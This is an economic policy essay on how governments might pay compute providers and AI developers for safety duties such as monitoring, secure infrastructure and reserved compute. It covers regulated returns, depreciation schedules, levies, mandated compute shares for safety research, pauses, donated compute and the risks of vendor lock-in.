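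Hird and colleagues, writing for the pipeline industry, show that higher returns and faster depreciation can largely substitute for each other. In one of their illustrations for gas pipelines, the allowed return had to be 1.2 percentage points higher to cover the risk of stranding. When they stopped increasing the asset base with inflation, the required increase fell to 0.57 points. When they also shortened the assets' remaining life from 35 years to 24, no increase was needed. For chips, faster depreciation seems the better choice, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that customers will leave.

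If the money is lost anyway, someone has to decide who pays. Simshauser argues in *Monopoly Regulation, Discontinuity and Stranded Assets* (2017) that neither full nor zero recovery is a credible policy, and that how to divide the loss between investors and customers is a political choice that analysis can't settle. A government would do well to make that choice before a provider buys the chips.

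### How telecom regulators used tilted annuities

Telecom regulators faced falling equipment prices long before anyone proposed regulating AI data centers. After 1996, US telephone companies had to rent parts of their networks to competitors. Regulators set the rent by estimating what an efficient network would cost to build at current prices, a method called TELRIC.

The telephone companies complained that they couldn't recover their costs this way, and Mandy and Sharkey (2003), in *Dynamic Pricing and Investment from Static Proxy Models*, a working paper published by the US telecom regulator, found that the complaint had merit. Regulators would set a flat price that repaid the investment over its whole life, then recalculate it a few years later using cheaper equipment and lower it. The company had accepted slow repayment because it expected the flat price to last, but it never received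 that price for long enough to recover its costs.

In Mandy and Sharkey's example, a $100 asset lasts 12 years, the allowed return is 11.25%, equipment gets 10% cheaper each year, and regulators recalculate prices every three years. The company recovers only about $74 of its $100. Raising every price by 35% lets it recover the full amount. The corrected prices then fall at the same rate as equipment costs, as in a tilted annuity, and the company breaks even however often the regulator reviews them.

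The error would be worse with accelerators. A flat annuity for the example cluster is $26.4 million a year. If the regulator reset it each year to the cost of new chips, the payments would fall by 30% a year and the provider would recover only $59 million of its $100 million. To recover the full amount, every payment would have to be 69% higher, which gives the tilted annuity, starting at $44.7 million.

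(If equipment prices rise, the same mistake overpays the company. A regulator that had reset a provider's price to match market rents in 2026 would have done just that.)

New Zealand used a tilted annuity when it set prices for Chorus's copper network in 2015. The Commerce Commission's *Final pricing review determination for Chorus' unbundled bitstream access service* (2015) deals separately with asset lives, price trends and the risk that new technology strands the network. According to Computerworld's *Chorus throws support behind copper price ruling* (2015), the monthly charge for the copper line rose from NZ$29.75 in the first year to NZ$31.68 in the fifth, while the charge for the broadband service that runs over it fell from NZ$11.44 to NZ$10.67. This fits with trenches getting more expensive to dig and electronics getting cheaper, although other inputs to the model could also have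 affected the prices.

The broadband charge fell by less than 2% a year, so a small error in the regulator's estimate of the trend would do little harm. For accelerators, the average decline is closer to 30% a year, and the trend can reverse for months.

Other countries have made the opposite choice. Australia's telecom regulator deferred much of the cost recovery to later years, and the economist Ergas found that the prices it set did not recover total costs over time. European regulators mostly value telecom networks at current rather than historical cost, according to BEREC's *Regulatory Accounting in Practice 2024* (2024). Valuing chips at current cost is safe only if depreciation also covers their yearly fall in value. Otherwise the provider loses money at every revaluation, as the American telephone companies did.

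### Earning more by spending more

So far the allowed return has equaled the cost of capital. If it is higher, the company earns extra profit on every dollar it invests:

Extra profit = (allowed return − cost of capital) × asset base

The company then has a reason to invest more than its customers need. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, two economists at RAND, described this incentive in 1962, now known as the Averch-Johnson effect. At an allowed return of 12% and a cost of capital of 10%, the example cluster earns the provider an extra $2 million in year one. The extra profit shrinks with the asset base, to $0.4 million in year five. It totals $6 million, with a present value of $4.8 million at the start.

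The provider can earn more extra profit by replacing chips early. In year four the old cluster would bring in only $0.8 million extra, while another $100 million of new chips would bring in $2 million. If the regulator lets the provider recover the undepreciated cost of the old chips, replacing them every three years instead of five raises the average asset base from $60 million to $80 million, and the extra profit from $1.2 million to $1.6 million a year. New accelerators come out often enough that the provider could always give a plausible reason for buying them.

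*Depreciation Policies in Regulated Companies*, a theoretical paper, shows how the depreciation rule alone can give a regulated company an incentive to replace assets when doing so is uneconomic. It identifies a class of rules that removes this incentive.

The effect can distort safety work too. A provider could monitor for suspicious workloads with $2 million of analysts a year, or with $8 million of equipment that does the same job for five years. The analysts are cheaper, at $7.6 million in present value. But the provider would earn about $390,000 in extra profit on the equipment and none on salaries, so it would choose the equipment. Customers would then pay about $0.8 million more for the same monitoring.

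The evidence for the effect is mixed. In the 1970s, Courville, Spann and Petersen each found signs of it in data on US electricity companies, while Boyes found none. Joskow argued in 1974 that the theory misdescribed how regulators behave. They reviewed prices now and then, often when a company asked, rather than holding it to a fixed return every day. Between reviews, a company could keep whatever it saved, which gave it a reason to avoid waste.

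Later studies compared similar power plants under different rules. Fowlie (2010) found that when US plants had to cut pollution, those in deregulated markets were less likely to choose the options that needed the most capital. Cicala (2015) found that coal plants used less capital-intensive methods of cutting sulfur pollution after deregulation. These comparisons are more convincing than the older ones, but they don't prove that allowed returns were too high, because a regulated company might prefer expensive equipment only because it is sure to get its money back.

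The combined asset base of Australia's regulated electricity networks roughly tripled between 2004 and 2018, from A$32 billion to A$93 billion, although demand shrank for several of those years. Stricter reliability standards and forecasts of rising demand drove much of the spending, so the Averch-Johnson effect explains at most part of the growth. AI providers are also investing on forecasts of rising demand. Under a regulated return, customers would pay if those forecasts were wrong.

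A return that is too low discourages investment. At an allowed return of 8%, the example cluster would lose $4.8 million in present value, so a provider with a choice wouldn't buy it. Connect Europe (2026), a telecom lobby group whose members would earn more if allowed returns rose, says regulators systematically underestimate the cost of capital and so discourage investment.

### Should the cloud be a utility?

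Several groups already want governments to regulate cloud computing as a utility, more because of market power than AI safety. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* criticizes the dominance of the three largest cloud companies and the cost of leaving them. Customers can move data into a cloud for free but may pay thousands of dollars to move it out. The same companies also design chips, sell AI models and invest in AI developers, so they compete with their own customers. The paper cites a US Federal Trade Commission finding that large cloud companies gave firms they had invested in better access to scarce chips than smaller startups got.

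It proposes six measures:

- separating cloud companies from their other businesses
- requiring them to treat customers neutrally
- making it easier to move data and services between clouds
- designating the cloud as critical infrastructure
- restricting foreign adversaries' ownership or control of US providers
- requiring providers to identify their customers.

Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025), in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, want state utility commissions to enforce transparent prices, equal treatment and compatibility between clouds. Their model is railroad regulation, which ended secret rebates of up to 50% for large customers such as Standard Oil. They argue that computing power suits this kind of regulation because providers can meter it and sell it to everyone on the same terms. But they acknowledge that nobody has successfully applied public utility law to a new industry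 in decades.

Neither proposal includes an asset base or an allowed return. Both would regulate how cloud companies treat customers and leave prices mostly to the market. The Accelerator's list includes customer identification but no way for providers to recover its cost.

Equal treatment could also conflict with AI safety. Utilities usually have to serve everyone who pays. Nie and colleagues complain that cloud companies have cut customers off for political reasons, citing Amazon's suspension of the social network Parler in 2021. But a compute provider enforcing rules on AI training would have to cut off customers who broke them. A law could require equal treatment and still allow this enforcement if it listed the permitted reasons for refusing service and gave customers a quick way to appeal.

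Glenn Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure, objects to the whole comparison with utilities in *A critique of the call for public AI*, which annotates an earlier Vanderbilt report that called for utility-style regulation of the AI industry. His best argument is that an electricity company and its customers are stuck in the same place, while AI companies compete worldwide and could move their work to countries with lighter rules. He also doubts that the industry lacks competition, since AI companies are racing each other and have no clear path to overall profit.

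The geographical objection to a regulated return is nearly decisive when the customers are ordinary developers. Full recovery depends on customers having no other supplier. Energy Consumers Australia notes that governments generally regulate the prices of power lines and gas pipes because these are natural monopolies, where a second network would be wasteful. Cloud computing doesn't fit that description, because three large companies and many smaller ones already supply it. A developer facing a regulated price of $24 million in year four could buy the same computing abroad for $15 million.

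Lockwood's objection is weaker for secure government work. A government testing a dangerous model can't simply send it to the cheapest country, and it may have only one or two accredited sites to choose from. A regulated return might suit those sites even if it would be a mistake for the cloud industry as a whole.

Lockwood also says the Vanderbilt report's comparison with railroads and coal fails because a data center is useless without GPUs. That is a fair warning about regulating the building and the chips separately.

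### Buildings on one schedule, chips on another

Regulated returns work best for assets that last. Sizewell C, a nuclear power station being built in eastern England, should run for about 60 years. The British government and private investors approved the £38 billion project in July 2025. A 2022 law lets its owner charge electricity suppliers during construction, and the suppliers pass the charge on, at about £1 a month for a typical household. Hardly anyone will give up electricity to avoid the charge, so investors can expect repayment over a very long period.

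Early payment also keeps financing costs down. If a company spends $100 million and earns nothing for three years, investors who require 10% a year need $133 million by the time the plant opens. If customers pay the 10% each year during construction, the company still has only $100 million to recover. For a data center that takes a year to build, the difference is only $10 million.

A $100 million plant with a 60-year life and straight-line depreciation costs customers $11.7 million in the first year, including a $10 million return. If the plant lasts only 50 years, the regulator should have set that charge about $0.3 million higher. For the example cluster, a life of four years instead of five adds $5 million to the first-year charge.

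This suggests splitting a data center in two. The building, power connection and other long-lived parts would earn a regulated return. The chips would be on short contracts whose price falls each year. Take a site with $100 million of buildings and power equipment that last 25 years, and $100 million of chips that last five. The table compares three ways to pay for it, assuming a 10% return and a building that loses value evenly:

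| Method | Payment in year 1 ($ million) | Payment in year 3 ($ million) | Still to recover after year 3 ($ million) | Stranded if customers leave then ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 15-year schedule for everything | 33.3 | 30.7 | 160.0 | 49.2 |
| Regulated return, 25 years for the building and 5 for chips | 44.0 | 39.2 | 128.0 | 17.2 |
| Split: regulated building, falling price for chips | 58.7 | 35.1 | 110.8 | 0 |

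The split does well here, but the zero assumes another tenant would want the building. An ordinary data hall with a power connection should find one easily while power is scarce. A shielded facility built for one government program might not, and $88 million of its cost would still be unrecovered after three years. Sizewell C's investors can rely on millions of electricity customers, while investors in a secure data center would depend on a single customer with a yearly budget. A regulator's promise gives them little protection if the legislature can cancel the program. The law would have to commit the government to repay the building's cost even if it stopped using it, or spread that cost over payers who can't easily leave.

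Some of a secure facility's locks, encryption devices and monitoring equipment will need replacing before the building does, because attackers will improve. If $20 million of this equipment went onto the 25-year schedule and became obsolete after five years, the operating period in RAND's design, customers would still owe $16 million for it while paying for its replacement. It belongs on a short schedule with the chips, as does any cooling equipment that suits only one generation of accelerators.

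The provider would have an incentive to misclassify equipment. At an allowed return two points above the cost of capital, $100 million spent on a 25-year asset is worth $12.7 million in extra profit, compared with $4.8 million for five-year chips, so the provider would rather classify equipment as part of the building. If the allowed return is below the cost of capital, it would rather classify equipment as chips. The regulator therefore needs a fixed list of what counts as part of the building, and should decide how to classify new types of equipment before the provider buys them.

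A different company could own the chips, which would make it harder to hide their cost in the building's cost. Lockwood's warning then applies, because the building is useless until the chips arrive. In the example, the "used and useful" rule would cost the building's owner $14 million for each year of waiting, even if the chip company caused the delay. Their contract should require whichever company causes a delay to pay for it.

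## Making developers, customers or donors pay

Under a regulated return, customers repay the provider at prices a regulator has set. A government can also avoid paying or setting prices by imposing a duty on providers and leaving them to recover the cost, taxing computing power, telling developers how to use the machines they already rent, or relying on donations.

### A duty without payment

Most proposals for compute providers include no payment, and the 2024 US proposal on customer identification was no exception. Suppose a monitoring law adds 10 cents to the cost of every accelerator-hour. The share of that cost that reaches customers through higher prices, known as pass-through, depends on competition. In a textbook model with n identical providers and demand that falls steadily as the price rises:

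Pass-through = n / (n + 1)

A monopolist would raise its price by 5 cents and absorb the rest, because a larger increase would lose it too many sales. Three providers would raise theirs by 7.5 cents, and twenty by about 9.5 cents, since competition leaves them little profit to absorb the cost. If only one of three providers had the duty, perhaps because the others operated abroad, the price would rise by 2.5 cents and that provider would lose business to its rivals.

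The model assumes that providers can adjust how much they sell. But in a shortage they rent out every chip they have, and the price is whatever the keenest customers will pay, regardless of the providers' costs. The cost of a new legal duty would then come out of providers' profits until chips became plentiful or they bought fewer of them. Chips were scarce in 2026, so providers would probably have paid most of the cost of a monitoring law, at least at first.

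A fixed cost, such as writing a compliance program, is the same however many hours a provider sells, so it gives the provider no new reason to raise its price. If a higher price would earn more, the provider would already be charging it. Customers bear the cost only later, if it drives some providers out of the market and the rest raise prices because they face less competition.

Small providers are the most likely to leave. The Department of Commerce estimates that customer identification costs a provider at least $15,000 a year, which is 0.75% of revenue for a company with sales of $2 million. Its highest estimate, $93,000, is 0.005% of revenue for a company with sales of $2 billion. Security costs more, and it also takes a larger share of income at small sites. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock costs about $2.1 million a year, which is 1.8% of the rental income from a 5-megawatt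 site and 0.09% of the income from a 100-megawatt one.

A law could exempt small providers, but customers with something to hide would then know which providers to use. Egan and Heim's compute threshold partly avoids this problem, because a small provider with no very large customers would have little to do, and one that accepted a very large customer could presumably afford to check that customer.

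### A levy on computing power

A levy lets companies pay for safety work without having to do it themselves. Every provider contributes in proportion to its size, and the government spends the money wherever it buys the most safety. This is easier on small providers than a fixed compliance cost. Providers will try to pass on the levy as they would any other cost, so it doesn't settle who pays in the end.

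The idea has had little attention. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the economist Jones asked, on the last page of a 2025 paper, whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research.

The rate could be low. Holding the example cluster in reserve costs $44.7 million in its first year. A 1% levy would raise that from $4.5 billion of rental income, which is less than two 100-megawatt data centers earn in a year at the prices Phillips-Robins and colleagues used. The levy would also raise more when rents rose, so during a shortage it could still buy roughly the same amount of computing time, while a fixed grant would buy less.

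Choosing what to tax is harder:

| What the levy applies to | Does it cover a company's own data centers? | What happens as chips get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Rental income | No, because nobody pays rent | The levy stays the same share of the price |
| Purchases of chips | Mostly, but a company that designs its own chips could understate their price | The levy stays the same share of the price |
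| Each unit of computing power | Yes | The levy becomes a larger share of the price |

A fixed charge per unit of compute would grow quickly as a share of the price. If equivalent compute gets 30% cheaper each year, a charge equal to 5% of the price today would equal about 15% after three years. That might suit a government that wanted to slow the growth of AI, but one that only wanted to fund research would have to keep cutting the charge.

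The revenue subject to a levy can also shrink. US phone companies pay a share of their interstate and international revenue into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes rural and low-income service, and many list the charge on customers' bills. The rate rose from about 6% in 2000 to more than 36% in 2025, partly because people moved to internet services that the levy didn't cover. The revenue subject to a levy on rented GPUs could shrink in the same way if developers built their own data centers.

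Raising money for a project also doesn't guarantee that the project gets done. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour toward a permanent site for their waste. The government stopped collecting the fee in 2014, after a court objected that the government had no credible plan for the site, and tens of billions of dollars remained unspent. A levy for AI safety would need a useful way to spend the money from the start.

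### Minimum shares of compute

A government could require AI developers to provide computing power instead of money. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, includes such a proposal. Developers would have to devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

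The safety requirement would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies secretly spent all of it on capability research. The government would raise it once the arrangement seemed to work. Developers could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

Safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, so the AI Futures Project would require developers to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then pay for the computing while its competitors got the benefit. However, developers might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the research less relevant to the models they sell. The project calls its ideas tentative and says it developed them in less than a week.

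For a provider, little need change at first. Take a developer that rents a whole 100-megawatt site for $200 million a month. The starting shares here are the ones Gan assumes:

| Use | Before (megawatts) | After (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 45 | 70 |
| Safety research | 5 | 25 |
| Capability research | 50 | 5 |

The provider still collects $200 million. The developer bears the cost because it now devotes another $40 million of computing each month to safety research that brings in no direct revenue.

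Selling more to customers could pay for some of that, though perhaps not much. Gan cites estimates that demand for language model output rises by just over 1% when the price falls by 1%. If every developer raised the share of its compute used for sales from 45% to 70%, prices would have to fall a long way to attract enough buyers. If demand rose by 1.1% for each 1% cut in price, selling 56% more output would bring in only about 4% more revenue. These are short-run estimates, and customers may respond more strongly over time. Anthropic has said that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available, so a single developer might sell the extra capacity without cutting prices much.

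When its lease ends, a developer that can use only 5% of its compute for capability research may not want another large training cluster. The provider could then lose revenue, depending on how well the cluster it already has serves ordinary customers.

### Customers or capability research?

The extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. The AI Futures Project would take it from capability research and give customers more compute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare the two sources. The model covers a single lab from when AI can do all software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task.

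The lab divides its compute into a share x for capability research, s for safety research and i for customers, with x + s + i = 1. The shares start at 50%, 5% and 45%. Total compute doubles every six months, and development takes 18 months if nobody slows it down. The model has five parts:

1. The speed of development rises with the square root of the compute spent on capability research, and better models speed it up further. If the lab halved its research share, it would finish 4.1 months late.
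2. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab can study models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share, so going from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.
3. The monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI is (h + k × speed) × e^(−S). Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of moving to a stronger one. Adding up the monthly risks gives a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).
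4. The value of customer services rises with the square root of the compute customers get, adjusted for the quality of the model. Each further unit taken from customers therefore costs them more than the last.
5. A regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and limits any delay to 12 months.

If customers fund all the extra safety research at a constant rate, the safety share can rise to 14.8%, which leaves customers with 35.2%. In the model, the chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 58%.

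Gan then asks where one more percentage point should come from. If it comes from customers, they lose services but nothing is delayed. If it comes from capability research, the lab finishes 0.11 months later. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so this option cuts total risk by 25% more. But customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the lab frees from research when development ends.

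How much that wait costs depends on whether computers used for research can serve customers afterward:

| Source of one more percentage point | Loss of services (index units) | Cut in total risk, H | Cut in risk per unit of lost services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
| Research, if all the freed compute can serve customers | 0.66 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| Research, if none of it can | 0.37 | 0.041 | 0.111 |

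If all the compute used for capability research can go to customers when development finishes, they end up with 95% of the lab's compute. Delaying development is then expensive, so taking compute from customers is the cheaper way to reduce risk. If none of it can, customers stay at 45%, and taking compute from capability research is cheaper.

The break-even point lies between them. Finishing multiplies the value of customer services by the square root of the ratio of their new share to their old one. The two sources cost the same when this multiple is 1.343. Customers start from 35.2%, so to break even their share after completion would have to be 0.352 × 1.343², or 63.5%. Customers are the cheaper source if their share would be higher than that, and capability research is cheaper if it would be lower.

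Anthropic's stock-market filing, which Gan quotes, gives some support to both cases. In it, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" but also warns that the company could be left with leased infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs.

### How far to trust the 63.5%

The risk figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project, which offered the 75% "for the sake of example" and called it highly uncertain. The project also estimated that regulation could reduce the risk to around 40%, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. That choice determines how productive safety research is in the model. Gan says the results describe one scenario and do not estimate the real chance of catastrophe.

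The threshold turns out not to depend on the 75%, but several other inputs can reverse the answer:

| Change to the model | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on what the freed compute can do |
| Chance of catastrophe starts at 25% | 63.5% | Depends on what the freed compute can do |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
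| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services, up from 11.5% | 106.5% | Research |

(A threshold above 100% means research is cheaper whatever customers can use.)

The data on current shares are too weak to show which row is closest to reality. Anthropic reported that safety took about 6% of its research compute, but the figure covers only one week in 2026. Its accounts show that serving paying customers took at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% is above the 64% research share at which capability research becomes the cheaper source in every case. But that 73% also covers free users, the company's internal use of its models and some safety work, so the true research share could be well below 64%. Estimates of OpenAI's research and development share also vary, from about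 three-quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025.

The model also assumes that a regulator can see and enforce how the lab uses its compute, and that the danger ends when development does. Gan tests the second assumption and finds that continuing danger barely changes the threshold. A larger limitation for designing a payment is that the model has no prices, so a regulator could use it to decide which work to cut back but not who should pay for the compute.

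Its results on timing are useful to providers, though. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later risk, so a lab does better to spend heavily on safety at the start. In the best plan that changes safety's share of compute only once, the share is 25.8% for roughly the first year and 5% after that. A provider that built a cluster only for safety research would lose four-fifths of its demand almost at once. If it rented out ordinary accelerators instead, the developer could switch them to serving customers.

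### When chips stand idle

The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause, during which developers could use their compute only to serve outside customers. They would have to leave idle any compute they couldn't sell. If half of a 100-megawatt site stood idle for six months, the rent on that half would be $600 million, and switching it off would save only about $18 million in electricity.

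The lease determines who bears the $600 million. The developer still owes the rent under a take-or-pay contract, but if it pays by the hour, the provider loses the income. Many commercial contracts excuse a party when a new law prevents it from performing. Lawyers would argue over whether a pause does that, because the developer could still switch the machines on and serve any customers it had. If the developer went bankrupt, the loss would pass to the provider and its lenders whatever the contract said.

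A developer can also run out of money while its chips are busy. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator that caps monthly risk and sets a deadline for development. In the cheapest version of one policy that meets both limits, the lab devotes all its compute to safety research for 7.5 months before it resumes development. Customers lose only 4.1% of the value of five years of services, but a developer renting the 100-megawatt site would owe $1.5 billion in rent for those 7.5 months and have no income from customers.

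A government that causes losses like these may not have to compensate anyone. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use. Courts readily apply this when officials seize property, but much less often when a law only restricts its use. In a 1992 case about land, the Supreme Court said that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. A compute provider would therefore have a much stronger claim if the government confiscated its chips than if it barred customers from using them for training.

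Even where the government pays, the valuation date can greatly affect how much of the loss is covered. On the falling schedule used in earlier sections, the example cluster is worth $65.3 million after one year. If a halt to training cut rents in half, the cluster would be worth about $32.7 million the next day. Compensation at the later price would cover only half of the loss, because it would exclude the fall in value caused by the halt.

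*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deals more with ownership than with lost income. Large data centers could stay in place, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models under monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. The draft's notes suggest that the US could consolidate chips by using its power to take private property with appropriate compensation.

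An appendix describes other payments governments could make. They could buy chips, subsidize electricity for owners who put their chips in monitored facilities, and buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them in secret. For efforts within a country, the appendix rates these programs as very useful for clusters of about 16 to 100 H100s and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but doesn't list them as useful for clusters of 10,000 or more. The payments are meant to persuade small owners to come forward, and the appendix doesn't extend them to a large provider's lost rent.

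The agreement could also reduce the value of chips that their owners keep. Owners would need approval for any transfer, with at least 14 days' notice, and generally couldn't sell parts from chips they had retired. If a country withdrew from the agreement, it would have to send its large clusters abroad or disable them. Lenders would probably charge more to finance hardware under those conditions.

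### Permits, land and power

Governments can offer companies things other than money. In 2025, the last part of the Institute for Progress (IFP) series *Compute in America* proposed that the federal government create "Special Compute Zones" for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits, make land available and help finance power plants in these zones. In return, AI and cloud companies would commit to stronger security.

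The argument is that developers who spend enough to keep out state-backed hackers may fall behind competitors who don't, so they all spend too little. If better security comes with faster access to electricity, developers who spend more on it no longer fall behind.

Getting electricity sooner is worth far more to these companies than getting it at a lower price. IFP puts the capital cost of an H100 data center at about $45,000 per GPU, or $11,250 a year over four years, and the electricity at about 5% of that annual cost. A year of free electricity would therefore save the owner around $560 per GPU, while a three-month wait for a grid connection, with the chips already in place, would waste about $2,800 of capital per GPU.

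If a government sped up permits for all data centers, which might well be good policy, it could no longer offer faster permits in exchange for security. Faster permits also give the government no leverage once a site is open, since it can hardly take back a permit it issued early. Leasing federal land would work better, because the government could end the lease if the company broke its security commitments.

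The US came close to trying this. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centers, with some security requirements. IFP thought those requirements too weak and objected to the condition that the sites use only clean energy. President Trump revoked the order that July and issued another to speed up permits.

Helping to finance power plants would also expose the public to financial risk for longer than financing the chips would. IFP notes that energy projects usually take longer to pay back than an AI data center lasts. If demand for AI fell, the government could be left guaranteeing the debts of a power plant with no customer.

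The US Energy Department has used its land and electricity to obtain computing time. In October 2025, it announced a $1 billion partnership with the chip company AMD for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The department provides the site and power, its partners supply the machines and much of the capital, and the two sides share the computing time. It announced similar plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Argonne National Laboratory. These machines are for science and AI in general, but a government could use the same arrangement for safety research.

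The difficult part is deciding what share of the computing time the government should get. Suppose it provides electricity for the example cluster at $3.5 million a year and a $100 million building that costs $11.0 million a year. The hardware costs the company $44.7 million in the first year, so the government contributes about a quarter of the total. By year four, the hardware costs $15.3 million and the government contributes almost half. A fixed quarter of the computing time would therefore be fair at first but too little later. The government's share should rise as the chips age, or the company should have to replace them.

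### Donated compute

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project combines research grants with donated computing. It launched in July 2025 with about £15 million, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits for the researchers the project funds. Many academics could not otherwise afford large experiments, and a provider can hand out credits quickly because it already has the machines.

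A credit is worth less than its face value if the provider charges full price for the computing it buys. Amazon's on-demand prices for H100s are 1.7 to 2.9 times its reserved price, so £5 million of credits used at on-demand prices would buy as much computing as £1.7–2.9 million spent on reserved machines. The provider's own cost may be lower still if the machines would otherwise be idle. A government deciding how much recognition to give a donor should therefore count the computing time delivered, adjusted for chip speed.

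The same goes for the AI Futures Project's option of donating compute to nonprofits. A developer that could choose which chips to give away would presumably start with its oldest, so if the rule only set a number of chips, nonprofits would get many older ones, such as A100s.

A voluntary pledge of a fixed amount of compute also becomes a smaller share of a company's total as the company grows. In 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligent AI. If its total compute had doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, that fixed amount would have equaled 1.25% of the total after two years. OpenAI later disbanded the team it had set up for the work. A pledge of 20% of each year's compute would have kept pace, but the company could still have abandoned it.

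Britain had a similar experience with gambling companies, which for years contributed voluntarily to research and treatment for gambling addiction. Some gave as little as £1 a year. The government replaced the voluntary system with a compulsory levy in April 2025.

Donations suit projects that can end when the money runs out, such as an experiment or a prize for better verification methods. They are a poor way to fund customer monitoring, which has to continue even when the donor's profits fall.

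### Microsoft's free security upgrades

Free services can become expensive later. The best-documented case is in a 2024 article for which ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, interviewed eight former Microsoft employees.

In 2021, after Russian hackers stole data from several US agencies, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the government's security. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also let agencies upgrade to its most advanced security tools free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them.

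The upgrade moved agencies from Microsoft's G3 license to its G5, which had a retail price nearly 60% higher. Microsoft had tried for years to sell them the G5, with little success. Former salespeople told ProPublica that they expected agencies to keep the upgrade, because removing it and retraining staff would be slow and expensive. They also advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products that the upgrade had made redundant. According to the former salespeople, every part of the Defense Department that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, was paying for the G5 after its agreements came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023.

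Suppose the old license costs $100 per user each year and the new one costs $160. If the upgrade is free for the first year, it then adds $60 per user each year, or $240 over the next four years. After the free year, a competitor offers the same extra security for $40 per user each year, or $160 over the same four years. If switching costs $50 per user, the agency saves $30 per user by leaving. If switching costs $100, it stays with Microsoft and pays $80 more per user than the competitor would have charged.

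Microsoft rejects this account of its motives. It told ProPublica that its only aim was "to support an urgent request by the Administration" while state-backed hackers were attacking agencies. It said agencies didn't have to buy the licenses after the trial, could use other suppliers, and kept the upgrades because the products worked well. A Defense Department spokesperson said the department had tested products from several companies and followed the law on government purchases.

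The former employees' accounts are good evidence of what Microsoft's sales teams intended, although one of the few who gave their names now works for a competitor that says it lost business. The accounts don't prove that the government overpaid, because nobody knows what open competition would have cost or how many attacks the upgrades prevented. The government did get better security tools quickly, at a time when it badly needed them.

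Contracting experts told ProPublica that the free services had let agencies avoid competitive bidding, and one thought the offer might have broken the rule against gifts from contractors. Microsoft said it had agreed in writing not to be paid for the consulting, and that the free upgrades were a 100% discount on existing contracts. Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* (2024) reports that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft's bundling had broken antitrust law. Microsoft denied wrongdoing.

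AI companies have since made similar offers. In 2025, US agencies could get ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents, according to a later ProPublica article. The General Services Administration, which negotiates many federal purchases, warns agencies that the cost of using AI can grow quickly and advises them to set limits.

A provider that offered a government free monitoring software or a free year of secure computing could gain the same hold over it. Investigators would learn one company's tools, and years of usage logs might be stored in a format no other system could read. Before accepting, the government should agree with the provider on the price after the free period and on who pays to move the data. It should also schedule competing bids early enough to switch before the free period ends.

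## Checking that the service was delivered

A provider can keep its paperwork in order and still do poor work, whether or not it charges for the service. The cost audits in cost-plus contracts show where the money went, but they reveal little about whether an analyst would have noticed a dangerous customer or whether a thief could have reached the model weights.

### What a payer can count

Some parts of each service produce a number that the payer can check, but others become visible only when something goes wrong, so the payer has to test a sample of them.

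| Product | What a payer can count | What it can only sample |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Customers checked, logs kept, days taken to send a report | Dangerous customers that the provider missed |
| Secure infrastructure | Guards on duty, encryption devices installed, days taken to fix known flaws | Resistance to a skilled attacker |
| Reserved compute | Accelerators installed, hours available, time taken to answer a call | Whether the machines would work together in a real emergency |

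The dangerous customers that a provider misses are hard to count because nobody knows about them. If a provider reports 10, the true number could be 11 or 40.

The two kinds of measure can give very different impressions. American airports track how many passengers they screen and how long people wait. In 2015, according to leaked results, undercover investigators got fake weapons and explosives past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

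### Paying for flags

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains that when an employer rewards only the work it can measure, an employee with limited time will spend more of it on that work and less on other tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher who gets a bonus for test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

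Leaving out the worker's dislike of risk, their result for one countable task and one uncountable task comes down to:

Best reward = value of countable work − d × value of uncountable work

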